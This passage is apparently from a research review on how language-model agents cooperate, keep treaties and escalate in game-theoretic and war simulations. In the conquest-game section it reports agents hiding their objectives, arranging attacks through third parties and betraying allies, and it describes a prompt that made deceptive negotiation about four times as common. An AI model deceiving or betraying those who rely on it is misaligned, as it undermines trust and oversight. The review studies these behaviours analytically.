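Liu and colleagues tested a similar game, in which players either take a safe payoff or join a project that succeeds only if enough others join. They also tested a donation game, in which each player always earns more in the current round by giving nothing. After being trained to follow instructions, the models cooperated 70 to 85 percent of the time in the first game and only 9 to 16 percent in the second. For these small models, the temptation to give nothing seems to be a greater obstacle to cooperation than the fear that others won't join. Nobody has made the same comparison with Chupilkin's models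 and rules.

### Was attacking a mistake?

The calculation that restraint is worthwhile when *p* is at least 0.4 assumes that agents collect points in every round and want the highest total. The baseline prompt in Chupilkin's annex ranks the four outcomes from best to worst and includes the rule that an attack ends the game, but it doesn't include a goal to maximise, a probability of another round, or any mention of adding up payoffs over rounds.

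An agent could reasonably read the ranking as a list of ways the whole game can end, in which case nine peaceful rounds have no value in themselves. Attacking a peaceful partner gives the best ending in any round, so an agent gains nothing by waiting and risks being attacked first. If the partner attacks, attacking too is better than being the victim. On this reading, attacking at once is the correct choice, however long the game is.

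Sonnet's explanations describe peace as a series of payoffs over time, while much of GPT-5's reasoning compares single outcomes. The difference between 0 and 95 percent war in the baseline may therefore partly reflect how the models interpreted an incomplete description of the game, rather than how much they value peace. For the same reason, the baseline wars aren't good evidence of poor reasoning.

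The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compared the models' choices with backward induction, which predicts defection throughout if players know that the fifteenth round is the last. The models cooperated 89 to 95 percent of the time. But nobody had told them when the game would end, so their cooperation didn't violate the theory, and the second version withdrew the comparison.

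Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by specifying more carefully how long a game will continue. The experiments in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) set the chance of another round above the minimum needed for cooperation, and compare these games with fixed-length games of the same average length.

A clearer prompt may not be enough to produce cooperation. In their repeated games, Liu and colleagues told the models that the goal was long-run points and that there was a 99 percent chance of another round. By the same kind of calculation as above, cooperation in the donation game can be an equilibrium at every payoff they tested once that chance reaches about 91 percent. The cooperation rates of 9 to 16 percent come from these games, so the models mostly defected even though the prompt gave them good reason to cooperate.

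## Do agents keep the treaties and ceasefires they make?

In Chupilkin's game, GPT-5's agents proposed rules against surprise attacks, but the game had no action for signing an agreement. In larger strategy games, agents can agree in free text, as in Diplomacy, and a judge must then work out what they promised. A treaty can also be a move in the game, like attacking or building, in which case the game engine records who signed it and when.

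Free text lets agents make any deal they can describe, so researchers can study which terms the agents invent, how hard they bargain and whether they deceive each other.

When a treaty is a formal move in the game, it means the same thing for every pair of players, and the engine can record the exact turns on which it begins and ends. But how long it lasts is evidence about the agents only if the engine still lets them attack while the treaty is in force. The engine's record also leaves out side promises. If two agents sign a peace treaty and agree by message to divide up a third player's cities, only the treaty appears in the record.

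### Secret objectives and private deals

O'Neill and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, provide detailed evidence on agreements written in free text. In their conquest game, four players compete for 12 territories. Ten form four regions, one in each corner of the map, and the other two are chokepoints that control diagonal movement. Each player has a secret objective to control two regions in opposite corners, and the first to achieve its objective wins.

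Four corners have only two diagonals, so any two players want either the same regions or entirely different ones. Players with different objectives can help each other for most of the game. But only one can finish first, so a player has more reason to attack its partner as that partner gets closer to its objective.

On its turn, a player places new troops. It can then attack, send up to two troops to support a rival, and open one private negotiation. No rule enforces the deals, and breaches can be hard to detect because players see only the territories they own or border, and only the actions that they take or that target them. For example, a player may never find out that its partner broke a promise to attack a third player.

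The experiment has 1,136 games and 16,859 negotiations. In 82 games, one of 40 students and faculty members played against three models. The other games had only AI players, drawn from six models in the Gemini, Grok and GPT families.

GPT-5.2 lists the explicit promises in each negotiation, and ordinary code checks them against later actions. A deal may include non-aggression pacts, joint attacks, support or shared intelligence. Each player's promises count separately, so one side can keep a deal that the other breaks. Each promise counts as either kept or broken, so failing to send one promised troop weighs as much as invading an ally. GPT-5.2 can also record a promise's duration, but the published results don't include how long pacts lasted.

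A count of kept and broken promises can miss an attack that an agent arranges through another player. In one game, Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, then allied with both Blue and Green. On turn 6, it persuaded Blue to attack Green. Blue later betrayed Yellow, which pretended to forgive it, renewed the alliance and benefited from Blue's support. On turn 17, Yellow betrayed Blue and won. If Yellow had promised Green only that it wouldn't attack, it kept that promise on turn 6, even though it had arranged Blue's attack.

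### Were people less reliable than the models?

O'Neill and colleagues compared the human players with two groups of model players that started from the same 82 positions. One group was a mix of all six models, and the other was Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

| Player | Games won | Agreements kept | Deals accepted without a counteroffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.5% | 65.4% | 56.3% |
| Mixed models | 22.0% | 70.2% | 67.6% |
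| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.6% | 77.7% | 79.8% |

The paper's abstract describes people as significantly less reliable partners than the models, but the results support this only for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap between people and the mixed models is 4.8 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 43 percent of the time.

People bargained harder than the mixed models. They accepted 56.3 percent of their deals without a counteroffer, compared with 67.6 percent for the mixed models, although this difference narrowly misses the usual significance threshold (p = 0.057). People also walked away more often, reaching a deal in either 73.5 or 83.5 percent of negotiations (the paper gives both figures), compared with 94.0 percent for the mixed models.

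People also promised less, making 0.06 promises of support per deal compared with 0.38 for the mixed models. In the Diplomacy games of Duffy and colleagues, models broke promises to help far more often than promises to leave someone alone. If the same is true here, people had easier promises to keep and still didn't keep more of them. Checking this would require separate rates for each type of promise, but the paper gives only the total. Because the people played only against models, the results don't show how well they would keep promises to each other.

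### Did breaking deals win games?

O'Neill and colleagues then added instructions to one player's prompt and ran 162 games with each instruction. A judge used the private reasoning of the player who opened each negotiation to help decide whether it was deceptive.

| Added instruction | Games won | Agreements kept | Negotiations with deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 70.6% | 21.1% |
| Use deception when necessary | 32.7% | 62.2% | 83.0% |
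| Propose deals that favour you | 30.9% | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Ask for support | 30.9% | 69.6% | 22.9% |
| Keep to one partner | 16.7% | 77.0% | 7.4% |

The deception prompt raised the win rate the most, from 22.2 to 32.7 percent (from 36 wins to 53). Players with this prompt also broke more agreements, but a similar gain was possible without breaking more of them. The prompt to ask for support led to 50 wins and hardly changed the share of agreements kept.

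The deception prompt also changed what players said much more than whether they kept their agreements. Deceptive negotiations became about four times as common, but players still kept 62 percent of their agreements. The prompt instructs the player to convince others that actions benefiting it are also good for them, which doesn't require breaking any promise.

It is less clear how deception helped. With the support prompt, the promises of support players received rose from 0.29 to 0.56 per deal. With the deception prompt, the figure was only 0.31, so those players must have gained in some other way. They may have steered their rivals' attacks, or broken a few deals at decisive moments. Researchers could investigate this by comparing the territory players gained after breaking a deal with the territory they gained after keeping one in a similar position.

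All three gains are also somewhat uncertain, with p-values of 0.017, 0.024 and 0.041. A common correction for testing three prompts lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. At that threshold, the deception result is borderline and the other two are not significant.

When prompted to stick with one partner, players kept more of their agreements (77 percent). O'Neill and colleagues suggest that repeated dealings with the same partner make players more reliable. But the prompt told players to return to that partner every turn "regardless of circumstances", so they may have been following an instruction to be loyal. Players given this prompt also won fewer games, though the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

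Players broke about three in ten agreements, but deals were still valuable. A player barred from negotiating won only 12.3 percent of its games. The other three players could still make deals, so this measures the disadvantage of being left out, not whether negotiation makes the game more peaceful.

### Treaties as moves in Civilization

In games modelled on the *Civilization* series, each player leads a civilization over hundreds of turns, and declaring war, offering peace and signing a defense pact are separate actions. *Digital Player* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes CivAgent, an agent for Unciv, an open-source game of this type. Every five turns, CivAgent could choose up to three actions, including offering peace and inviting another player to attack a common enemy. The other player then agreed or refused.

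Four versions of CivAgent played in each of 50 matches, which lasted up to 250 turns. All four used GPT-3.5-turbo, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The last column below is the number of peace offers multiplied by the share accepted.

| Version of CivAgent | War declarations per match | Peace offers per match | Share accepted | Accepted offers per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 19.1 | 25.6 | 48.0% | 12.3 |
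| Step-by-step prompts | 9.8 | 22.2 | 54.6% | 12.1 |
| With a simulator | 12.9 | 15.3 | 50.0% | 7.7 |
| With a simulator and reflection on past games | 14.2 | 11.5 | 54.6% | 6.3 |

The four players between them declared war 56 times per match and accepted about 38 peace offers. Four players form only six pairs, so the same pairs seem to have gone back to war repeatedly. But these averages can't show how long peace lasted, because the two counts don't match. Two players can start a new war only after ending the last one, so 56 wars among six pairs would require at least 50 peace agreements. Either some declarations failed or had other targets, or some wars ended without an accepted peace offer.

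The rules also made such reversals easy. Unciv normally makes a player wait 10 turns after declaring war before making peace, and 10 turns between declarations of war. Wang and colleagues cut both waits to one turn to test how flexible and consistent the agents' diplomacy was. They also made conquest the only way to win, although matches ended with a score for overall strength, which includes population and technology.

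Two versions of CivAgent could use a simulator to compare the results of declaring war and staying at peace. The simulator can keep all other diplomatic relations fixed to prevent additional wars during the forecast. For an agent deciding whether to break a treaty, such a forecast would leave out the major risk that other players turn against it.

The game's save files record the turns left on each treaty and a history of diplomatic events. Wang and colleagues give this information to the agents, but they don't report how long treaties lasted or who broke them.

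A separate exercise outside the main game tests deception. One model writes a message to fool another, which must judge whether the message is sincere. Averaged over all opponents, GPT-4 was fooled 34 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 66 percent. But the published example of a deceptive message is mostly an offer of a research agreement and cultural exchange. Such an offer is insincere only if the sender doesn't intend to keep it, and the exercise has no later moves that would show whether it does.

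Refusing a treaty can be the more peaceful choice. In one CivAgent game, Egypt was at war with Greece and offered Rome a research agreement. Rome refused because it suspected that Egypt wanted to draw it into the war. This refusal would count as a failure of cooperation under a simple acceptance rate.

Tang and colleagues also include Civilization in DSGBench, their general test of decision-making, and describe diplomatic negotiation as one of the game's demands. However, the Civilization results count only toward the scores for strategic planning and adaptive learning, not toward those for social reasoning and team collaboration, where treaties would fit best. DSGBench records the game state and recent events at each decision, so a separate analysis of treaties might be possible.

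Their analysis of individual games also suggests that agents may break treaties because they have forgotten them, without intending to deceive anyone. In games such as Diplomacy, the models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, often lost track of important past events and then made inconsistent decisions.

### When the game's own AI declares war

*CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models in a longer and more complex game, Civilization V. The study ran 307 eight-player games with seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. The models set priorities and the game's built-in AI carries them out, so the models never declare war or sign a treaty themselves.

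A model can rate its relationship with each rival from −100 to 100 and set 26 personality traits from 0 to 10, including bias toward war, loyalty to agreements, forgiveness and deceptiveness. If the built-in AI then breaks a pact, it is hard to tell how far the model is responsible. The model may have set loyalty low, or the built-in AI might have broken the pact under any settings.

Chen and colleagues log each player's active wars, truces and defensive pacts every turn, but they use these records only to predict who will win. In their simplest prediction model, players with more active wars were less likely to win, other things being equal. Weak players may attract more attacks, so this doesn't show that war reduced a player's chances.

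The logs also contain the model's public and private ratings of each rival, along with its written reasons. Comparing these ratings before and after a pact broke down could show whether the model had been planning to turn on its partner, but the paper doesn't analyse them.

A follow-up study could separate the model's influence from that of the built-in AI. Chen and colleagues suggest reloading the same saved games to compare how models respond. Researchers could also load a game with a pact in force, change only the loyalty setting, and count how often the built-in AI breaks the pact. If the rate hardly changed, they could infer little about the model from a broken pact in the original games.

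### What it would take to time a ceasefire

None of these four studies measures how long ceasefires last. A study that did would need a record of:

- when the fighting began, when the players agreed to stop, and the exact terms, including any expiry date
- whether the rules block or punish attacks during the ceasefire
- every later attack between the two sides, and whether a model or a built-in AI ordered it
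- how the ceasefire ended, whether by attack, expiry, a new agreement, the elimination of a player or the end of the game
- whether either side could have attacked on each turn, and what it could have gained

The last item is necessary because two players whose forces can't reach each other can keep a ceasefire without any restraint. The study would also need a comparison with pairs that stopped fighting without an agreement. If those pairs stayed at peace just as long, the ceasefires may have made no difference.

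Even with a complete record, some ceasefires will still be holding when the game ends, which causes the same problem as games without an attack. Here are five invented ceasefires with no expiry date:

| Ceasefire | Turns it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | One side attacked |
| B | 10 | One side attacked |
| C | 8 | A third player eliminated one side |
| D | 12 | The game ended |
| E | 6 | The game ended |

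Neither side broke C, D or E, so 60 percent of the ceasefires were kept. But E had only six turns in which it could fail. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard method for such data, counts each ceasefire only for as long as it could be observed. All five lasted at least four turns, and A broke then, which leaves 80 percent. Only B and D lasted ten turns, and B broke then, which halves the estimated chance that a ceasefire lasts more than ten turns to 40 percent. A real study would need far more than five cases.

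The method assumes that ceasefires cut short for other reasons were as likely to break as the rest. This may not be true if the agents know when the game will end, so researchers should also report how many turns remained when each ceasefire began.

Some existing data might help. Chen and colleagues offer their full game records to academics on request. Wilkinson (2026), in *civ6-mcp*, has released Civilization VI data with a row for each player on each turn and all messages to and from the models. Researchers could use the messages to check whether an agent still remembered a promise when it broke it. The data also marks which games meet basic standards, including that nobody reloaded an earlier save to get a better result. Ceasefire studies need the same check, since a player that reloads after a betrayal removes the broken ceasefire from the final game.

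## Do messages, reputation, mediators or contracts make cooperation last?

In O'Neill and colleagues' conquest game, players broke about three in ten of their non-binding deals. Agents might be more reliable if they could exchange messages, meet the same partner repeatedly, see each other's records, hand their decisions to a mediator, or sign a contract that somebody enforces.

### What each arrangement does to the payoffs

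In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, two nations score 3 each if both hold back and 1 each if both attack. If only one attacks, it scores 5 and its victim scores 0.

Cheap talk means messages that bind nobody and don't directly change the players' scores. A nation that believes its partner's promise of restraint still scores 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back, so in a single round messages give a self-interested player no reason to hold back. Messages can help more in a repeated game, where mutual restraint and mutual attack may both be equilibria and the players need to settle on one.

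Repetition also leaves the payoff table unchanged, but a nation that attacks now for an extra 2 points may face attacks from its partner later. Reputation extends this threat of retaliation to players who change partners every round, because an attacker's next partner can see what it did and respond.

A mediator acts for any player that delegates its decision. Suppose the mediator announces that it will not attack if both nations delegate, but will attack on behalf of a nation that delegates alone. The table shows A's score.

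| | B delegates | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **A holds back** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **A attacks** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating never scores less than attacking, and it scores more when the other side also delegates. But if one nation attacks, the other gets 1 point whether it delegates or attacks. Mutual attack is therefore still an equilibrium, because neither nation gains by switching alone.

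A contract changes the payoffs themselves. Suppose each nation agrees to pay the other a fine if it attacks. Attacking a peaceful partner then earns 5 minus the fine, which is less than 3 if the fine is above 2. Against an attacker, holding back earns the fine, while attacking earns 1 because the two fines cancel out. So a fine above 2 makes restraint the best choice whatever the other side does. These are the scores with a fine of 3:

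| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **A attacks** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

If both hold back, nobody pays, so the contract costs peaceful nations nothing.

### Do messages bring more cooperation or only steadier play?

Messages made war less common in Chupilkin's experiment. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested messages in 19,200 games of ten rounds each. The agents didn't know how long the games would last. The study used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2.

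The four games assign the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 in different orders:

- The **prisoner's dilemma** has exactly the payoffs above.
- In **snowdrift**, mutual defection is the worst outcome, so it is better to give way to a partner that defects.
- In a **stag hunt**, mutual cooperation is the best outcome for both, but cooperating alone is the worst.
- In **harmony**, cooperating is best whatever the partner does.

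The researchers described each game in six ways: as a neutral interaction, business competition, environmental policy, a friendship, teamwork and international relations. In the international relations version, each agent represents a nation and chooses between two diplomatic strategies, labelled only A and B.

In half the games, each agent sent one short sentence before every round. The prompt set a limit of 20 tokens, though the software didn't enforce it. The prompt also told agents not to disclose their actions or strategy. An agent that followed this instruction could talk about shared benefits but couldn't promise a particular action, so the experiment doesn't test treaties.

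"Stabilizes" in the title means that agents changed their action less often from one round to the next. On average, agents switched 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent with them. Switching fell significantly in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and description. It rose significantly in five, all with friendship or teamwork descriptions. With the international relations description, it fell in 13 of 16 combinations and rose in none.

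An agent that attacks in all ten rounds is perfectly stable by this measure, so Lorè and colleagues also reported how often agents chose each action. The table shows the results for the prisoner's dilemma.

| Model | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with messages | Switching without messages | Switching with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 43.7% | 90.5% | 85.2% | 13.1% |
| Granite | 48.3% | 75.6% | 95.2% | 23.6% |
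| Falcon | 70.5% | 79.8% | 52.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemma | 71.8% | 82.3% | 44.0% | 21.5% |

With messages, agents cooperated more and played more steadily. Across all four models, both agents cooperated in 72 percent of rounds with messages, compared with 42 percent without.

The large gains for Qwen and Granite are partly due to how their agents played without messages. More than 80 percent of them alternated between the two actions for all ten rounds, which kept cooperation near 50 percent. They did the same in the harmony game, where defecting always loses points, so the alternation was hardly strategic. Messages seem to have disrupted this pattern. Falcon and Gemma agents alternated much less, and their cooperation rose by only about 10 percentage points, which is probably a better estimate of how messages affect agents that already play sensibly.

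Even this smaller gain may not come from the messages' content. The cooperative action was always labelled A, so a growing preference for the letter A would look like cooperation. The researchers also replayed decisions with the partner's latest message replaced by statements such as "The sky is blue." For Falcon, this unrelated text reduced expected switching by 4.8 points, about as much as the real message (4.4). For Qwen, the real message reduced it more (12.9 points, compared with 7.4). In the Welfare Diplomacy games of Mohammed and colleagues, real messages also helped more than random ones, so content matters in at least some settings.

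### Four arrangements in the same games

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts in the same games with the same models. They left out cheap talk because it can't make cooperation rational in a single round of a social dilemma. Their paper, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, uses four games:

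- In the **prisoner's dilemma**, the payoffs are 2 each for cooperation, 1 each for defection, and 3 and 0 if only one player defects.
- In the **public goods game**, three players each decide whether to put 1 point into a common fund. The fund grows by half and all three share it equally, so a player gets back only half a point for each point it contributes.
- In the **traveler's dilemma**, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other, until both charge 2.
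- In the **trust game**, one player decides whether to invest more money with another. The other decides, without seeing that choice, whether to share the returns. Each earns 10 if the first invests and the second shares, but the second can earn 20 by keeping everything.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o. Each model had instructions to maximise its own total points. Every combination of models played each game three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

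In a single round with no arrangement to support cooperation, the newer models defected almost every time in all four games. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and contributed about 20 percent of the time in the fourth, the public goods game.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. Scores run from 0, for the payoff players earn if everyone defects, to 100, for the payoff they earn if everyone cooperates. The scores for individual games are calculated from the published average payoffs.

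| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust | Traveler's dilemma | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 77 | 89 | 36 | 33 | 59 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41 | 67 | 4 | 17 | 32 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36 | 43 | 2 | 10 | 23 |
| Mediator | 83 | 81 | 67 | 47 | 70 |
| Contract | 84 | 78 | 71 | 88 | 80 |

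The score of 10 in the prisoner's dilemma without any arrangement comes mostly from GPT-4o. If one model in six cooperates half the time and the others never do, the score is about 8.

Contracts have the highest average score, but their lead depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, repetition scored 77 without any enforcer, 7 points below contracts, and in the trust game repetition did better than contracts. Contracts helped most in the public goods game, where repetition scored 33. That game has three players, so a contributor that withholds its point to punish a free rider also hurts the other contributor. In a war game, an agent can aim its retaliation at the attacker.

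The ranking of contracts above mediators is less certain, because the published margins of error are about 4 points for contracts and 8 for mediators. Both did far better than reputation.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these arrangements can support full cooperation as an equilibrium if another round is likely enough. In the repeated games, the models saw the last three rounds and were told that there was an 80 percent chance of another. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that defects gains 1 point immediately. If its partner retaliates for three rounds, it loses an expected 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or about 1.95 points. Defecting against such a partner lowers the player's expected total, so the low scores are due more to how the models played than to weak incentives.

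The researchers also simulated selection, in which models that earn more make up a growing share of the population. The models themselves did not learn. With no arrangement, the average score fell from 7 to 2 over 1,000 steps. It ended at about 99 with repetition and 100 with a mediator or a contract. GPT-4o was the weakest model under these arrangements, and its share usually shrank.

### Agents that write their own contracts

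The models also had to design the mediators and contracts. Each player proposed one and voted for the proposals it approved of, and the proposal with the most votes won. The players then chose whether to delegate to the winning mediator or whether to accept the winning contract.

Most proposals for the simpler games worked. In the prisoner's dilemma and trust game, 80 to 89 percent of proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. In the public goods game, 94 percent of proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as any alternative, whatever the others did. Contracts for the trust game were harder to design, and for most models only 50 to 67 percent met the same standard for cooperation. One good proposal was often enough, because the other models could recognise it and vote for it.

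A contract can still leave a signatory worse off. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, while Qwen3 averaged 1.78. Claude would have earned 1 point if everyone had defected. Its average is very uncertain (±0.62), but Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Total scores can therefore be high even when the result is unequal, which Nash welfare would penalise.

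The software in these games collects every payment, so the scores measure how agents behave when a contract is certain to be enforced. They don't measure whether agents would honor a contract they could break.

### Why cooperation weakens when partners change

A player attacked by a fixed partner can retaliate directly. When partners change, the player has to rely on strangers to retaliate, and they may misread the record of what happened.

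Suppose B attacks a peaceful player, A. C meets B next and attacks in response. When D later meets C, D sees only that C attacked somebody. If D treats C as an aggressor and attacks, C loses a peaceful partner for having punished B, and players will become less willing to punish.

A fuller record can solve this in theory, because D can also see that B attacked first. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can last if players use this information to apply a simple rule, under which a player loses its good standing only by defecting against a partner in good standing. But in their experiment, the fuller record lowered the average score from 32 to 23. The models may have handled the extra information poorly.

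The models also used the records badly. They punished bad records, defecting 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner that had defected in its previous round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet. If a good record isn't rewarded, a self-interested agent has little reason to build one.

Many agents had bad records from the first round, when all models except the two versions of Gemini undercut other players in the traveler's dilemma and withheld contributions in the public goods game 50 to 100 percent of the time.

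The models' choices showed little sign of taking future rounds into account. In the prisoner's dilemma with simple records, the average payoff was 1.54 when the chance of another round was 70 percent, 1.41 at 80 percent and 1.32 at 90 percent. Theory predicts that payoffs should rise with the chance of another round, because a good reputation is more valuable in a longer game.

Other experiments suggest that the effect of changing partners depends on the model. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares people and models with fixed and shuffled partners. People cooperated 56.1 percent of the time with fixed partners and 28.5 percent with shuffled ones. Gemma's cooperation fell only from 93 to 88 percent, Phi's rose from 28 to 50 percent, and Qwen cooperated in every round either way.

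A model that always cooperates doesn't need a reputation system, but others can exploit it, just as the exploiter took advantage of disarmed agents in Welfare Diplomacy. Retaliation helps to prevent this. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) ran language models against 240 classic strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models tended to start by cooperating, retaliated when provoked, and were generous. They detected a change in the opponent's strategy within a few rounds. Playing this way sustains cooperation in repeated games with a fixed partner.

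### Unfamiliar partners in the Concordia contest

Real negotiations also require agents to work out what cooperation means in a new situation. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that tested this ability. Twenty-five teams submitted agents without knowing the final scenarios or the partners their agents would meet. All the agents ran on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and the teams could change only the surrounding software, such as the agent's memory.

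The five text-based settings included haggling over fruit, organising a strike and choosing a pub with friends. In the one closest to war and peace, players had to negotiate an alliance between two villages threatened by raiders, then persuade their own villagers to contribute to it. In some scenarios, most of the players were copies of the submitted agent, which tested whether cooperation lasted when a few outsiders were present. In others, the submitted agent was in the minority and had to adapt to the group.

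Scores ranged from 0, the lowest possible in each scenario, to 1, the highest, and depended on how many players cooperated. The average was 0.426. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline agent designed to act rationally.

Agents scored about 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior. The lowest-scoring agents were especially weak at discouraging antisocial behavior. This matters for lasting peace because a group that can't deter aggression stays peaceful only as long as no one becomes aggressive.

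The results are mainly of historical interest because they cover one small model from 2024. Smith and colleagues also note that several teams' agents scored much higher on the practice scenarios, so the low scores may partly reflect agents tailored too closely to those scenarios. CoopEval has since tested newer models with mixed partners, but in simple payoff games with no conversation.

### Cooperating with a partner that chooses as you do

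Agents may also cooperate because they expect their partner to make the same choice. If two nations are certain to choose alike, each gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 point if neither does, so holding back looks better.

Holding back can be A's better option even if A isn't certain that B will make the same choice as A. If A believes the probability of this is *m*, A's expected score is 3*m* for holding back and *m* + 5(1 − *m*) = 5 − 4*m* for attacking. Holding back is better when *m* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

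Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theorists accept it because A's choice is evidence of what B will do. Causal decision theorists reject it because A's choice doesn't cause B's and, whatever B does, A scores more by attacking.

In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. The models' apparent loyalty to copies of themselves depended on whether they expected the partner's choices to match their own. When the choices matched, they cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy.

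*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave nine models a score for how similar their partner was to them. Six always defected at 0 percent similarity, always cooperated at 100 percent, and switched fully to cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. The GPT model defected at every level. Claude's cooperation rate peaked at 70 percent when the similarity score was 80 percent, then fell to zero at higher scores.

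Agents that expect their partners to be similar to them can cooperate without messages or an enforcer, but this is a fragile basis for peace. The expectation disappears if an agent learns that its partner runs on a different model, or suspects that the partner has different instructions. Agents that know they are playing against copies of themselves may therefore look more peaceful than they would with other partners.

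### Does stronger reasoning make models less cooperative?

Tewolde and colleagues cite Li and Shirado (2025) and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models cooperate less and take advantage of others' contributions more often. Reasoning could plausibly have this effect because a model that works through the payoff table will find that defecting scores more in a single round.

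The CoopEval results complicate this claim. In single rounds, Gemini 3 Flash almost always defected, with or without reasoning, and so did Qwen3-30B, which isn't a reasoning model. But Qwen3's prompt asked it to think step by step, so Gemini provides the only direct comparison. Gemini also cooperated so rarely without reasoning that the experiment could hardly have shown reasoning reducing cooperation. CoopEval suggests that developers may now train most models on text written by reasoning models. If so, turning reasoning off wouldn't remove its influence.

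When cooperation was in its interest, Gemini scored about the same with and without reasoning (63 and 65 under repetition, 87 and 85 with a mediator). GPT-4o, which cooperated most in single rounds, scored only 24 with a mediator because it often failed to delegate. In some cases it recognised the better choice but still acted at random to "stay unpredictable". When the newer models explained why they cooperated, they mostly cited their own gain or the stability of the outcome.

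Differences between developers may matter more than reasoning. Across the 25 models Affonso tested, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 percent, and a model's developer helped predict its rate. Cuhel and colleagues found that the same instruction to be "rational" raised cooperation in some model families and lowered it in others.

The evidence suggests that more capable models often defect when defection earns more and the prompt tells them to maximise their own points, but that they also make better use of rules that reward cooperation. It is still unclear whether reasoning itself changes how much they care about others, because most of these prompts told them to care only about their own score.

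### From payoff tables to wars over territory

In a payoff table, both players start each round with the same strength and choices, but a war can permanently change a nation's strength and the choices it has. A nation that loses its army can't retaliate, and one that loses all its territory can't benefit from a good reputation. Reputation also depends on other players seeing what happened, but in the conquest game of O'Neill and colleagues, players can't observe many of their rivals' actions.

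The fine needed to deter an attack grows with the value of conquest. In the prisoner's dilemma, attacking a peaceful partner gains 2 points once. If the attacker instead gains 2 extra points in each of ten rounds, the fine has to exceed 20. In the invented Welfare Diplomacy game described earlier, the exploiter finished 36 points ahead of a peaceful player, so a fine of 3 wouldn't have deterred it. A fine that is large enough now may be too small once one side grows stronger.

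Somebody also has to collect the fine from the attacker, which may now be the strongest player, and the states in Fearon's account have no authority above them to do this. Other nations could enforce the contract together, but each might prefer to leave the job to the others, as in Welfare Diplomacy. Payment can be a problem even between willing parties. Tewolde and colleagues note that a transfer may be worth less to the receiver than to the giver, as when someone gives up an object with sentimental value. The same might be true of a nation giving up its homeland.

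A mediator needs even more power than a contract, because it has to control the armies of every nation that delegates and know who has delegated before any fighting starts. In the mediator table, A scores 1 if it delegates and B attacks, because the mediator attacks at the same time. If the mediator finds out about B's surprise attack only after it has succeeded, A scores 0. Delegating is then riskier than attacking, which weakens the case for trusting the mediator.

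Binding agreements can also make war more likely for players left out of them. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between some agents can become collusion against others. In standard Diplomacy, an enforceable non-aggression pact between two powers would let both leave their shared border undefended and send more units against a third power.

They did not test games in which players make a series of moves and their positions change, leaving these to future research. Researchers could start with a game like Softmax's league, where agents can already make pledges that software checks, then add a fine for breaking a pledge and vary how reliably the game collects it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fine collected with probability *e* has to exceed 2/*e* to deter an attack on a peaceful partner, so a fine collected half the time has to be above 4. In a game with territory, the researchers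 would first need to estimate how much an attacker gains, for example with an exploiter like the one Mukobi and colleagues built.

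## Why do simulated crises so rarely de-escalate?

Crisis simulations give agents more peaceful options than most of the games discussed so far. An agent can open peace talks, pull back its troops, disarm or surrender by choosing that action from a list. Yet in one major experiment tensions mostly rose, and in another no agent made a concession.

### Eight nations and a list of actions

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) gives each of eight agents a nation named after a color. Each nation has a history, a set of goals, and figures for attributes such as military capacity, trade and political stability. The descriptions draw loosely on real countries and put some nations at odds from the start. Orange, for example, wants to restore its historic borders by any means available, which brings it into conflict with its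 neighbor Purple.

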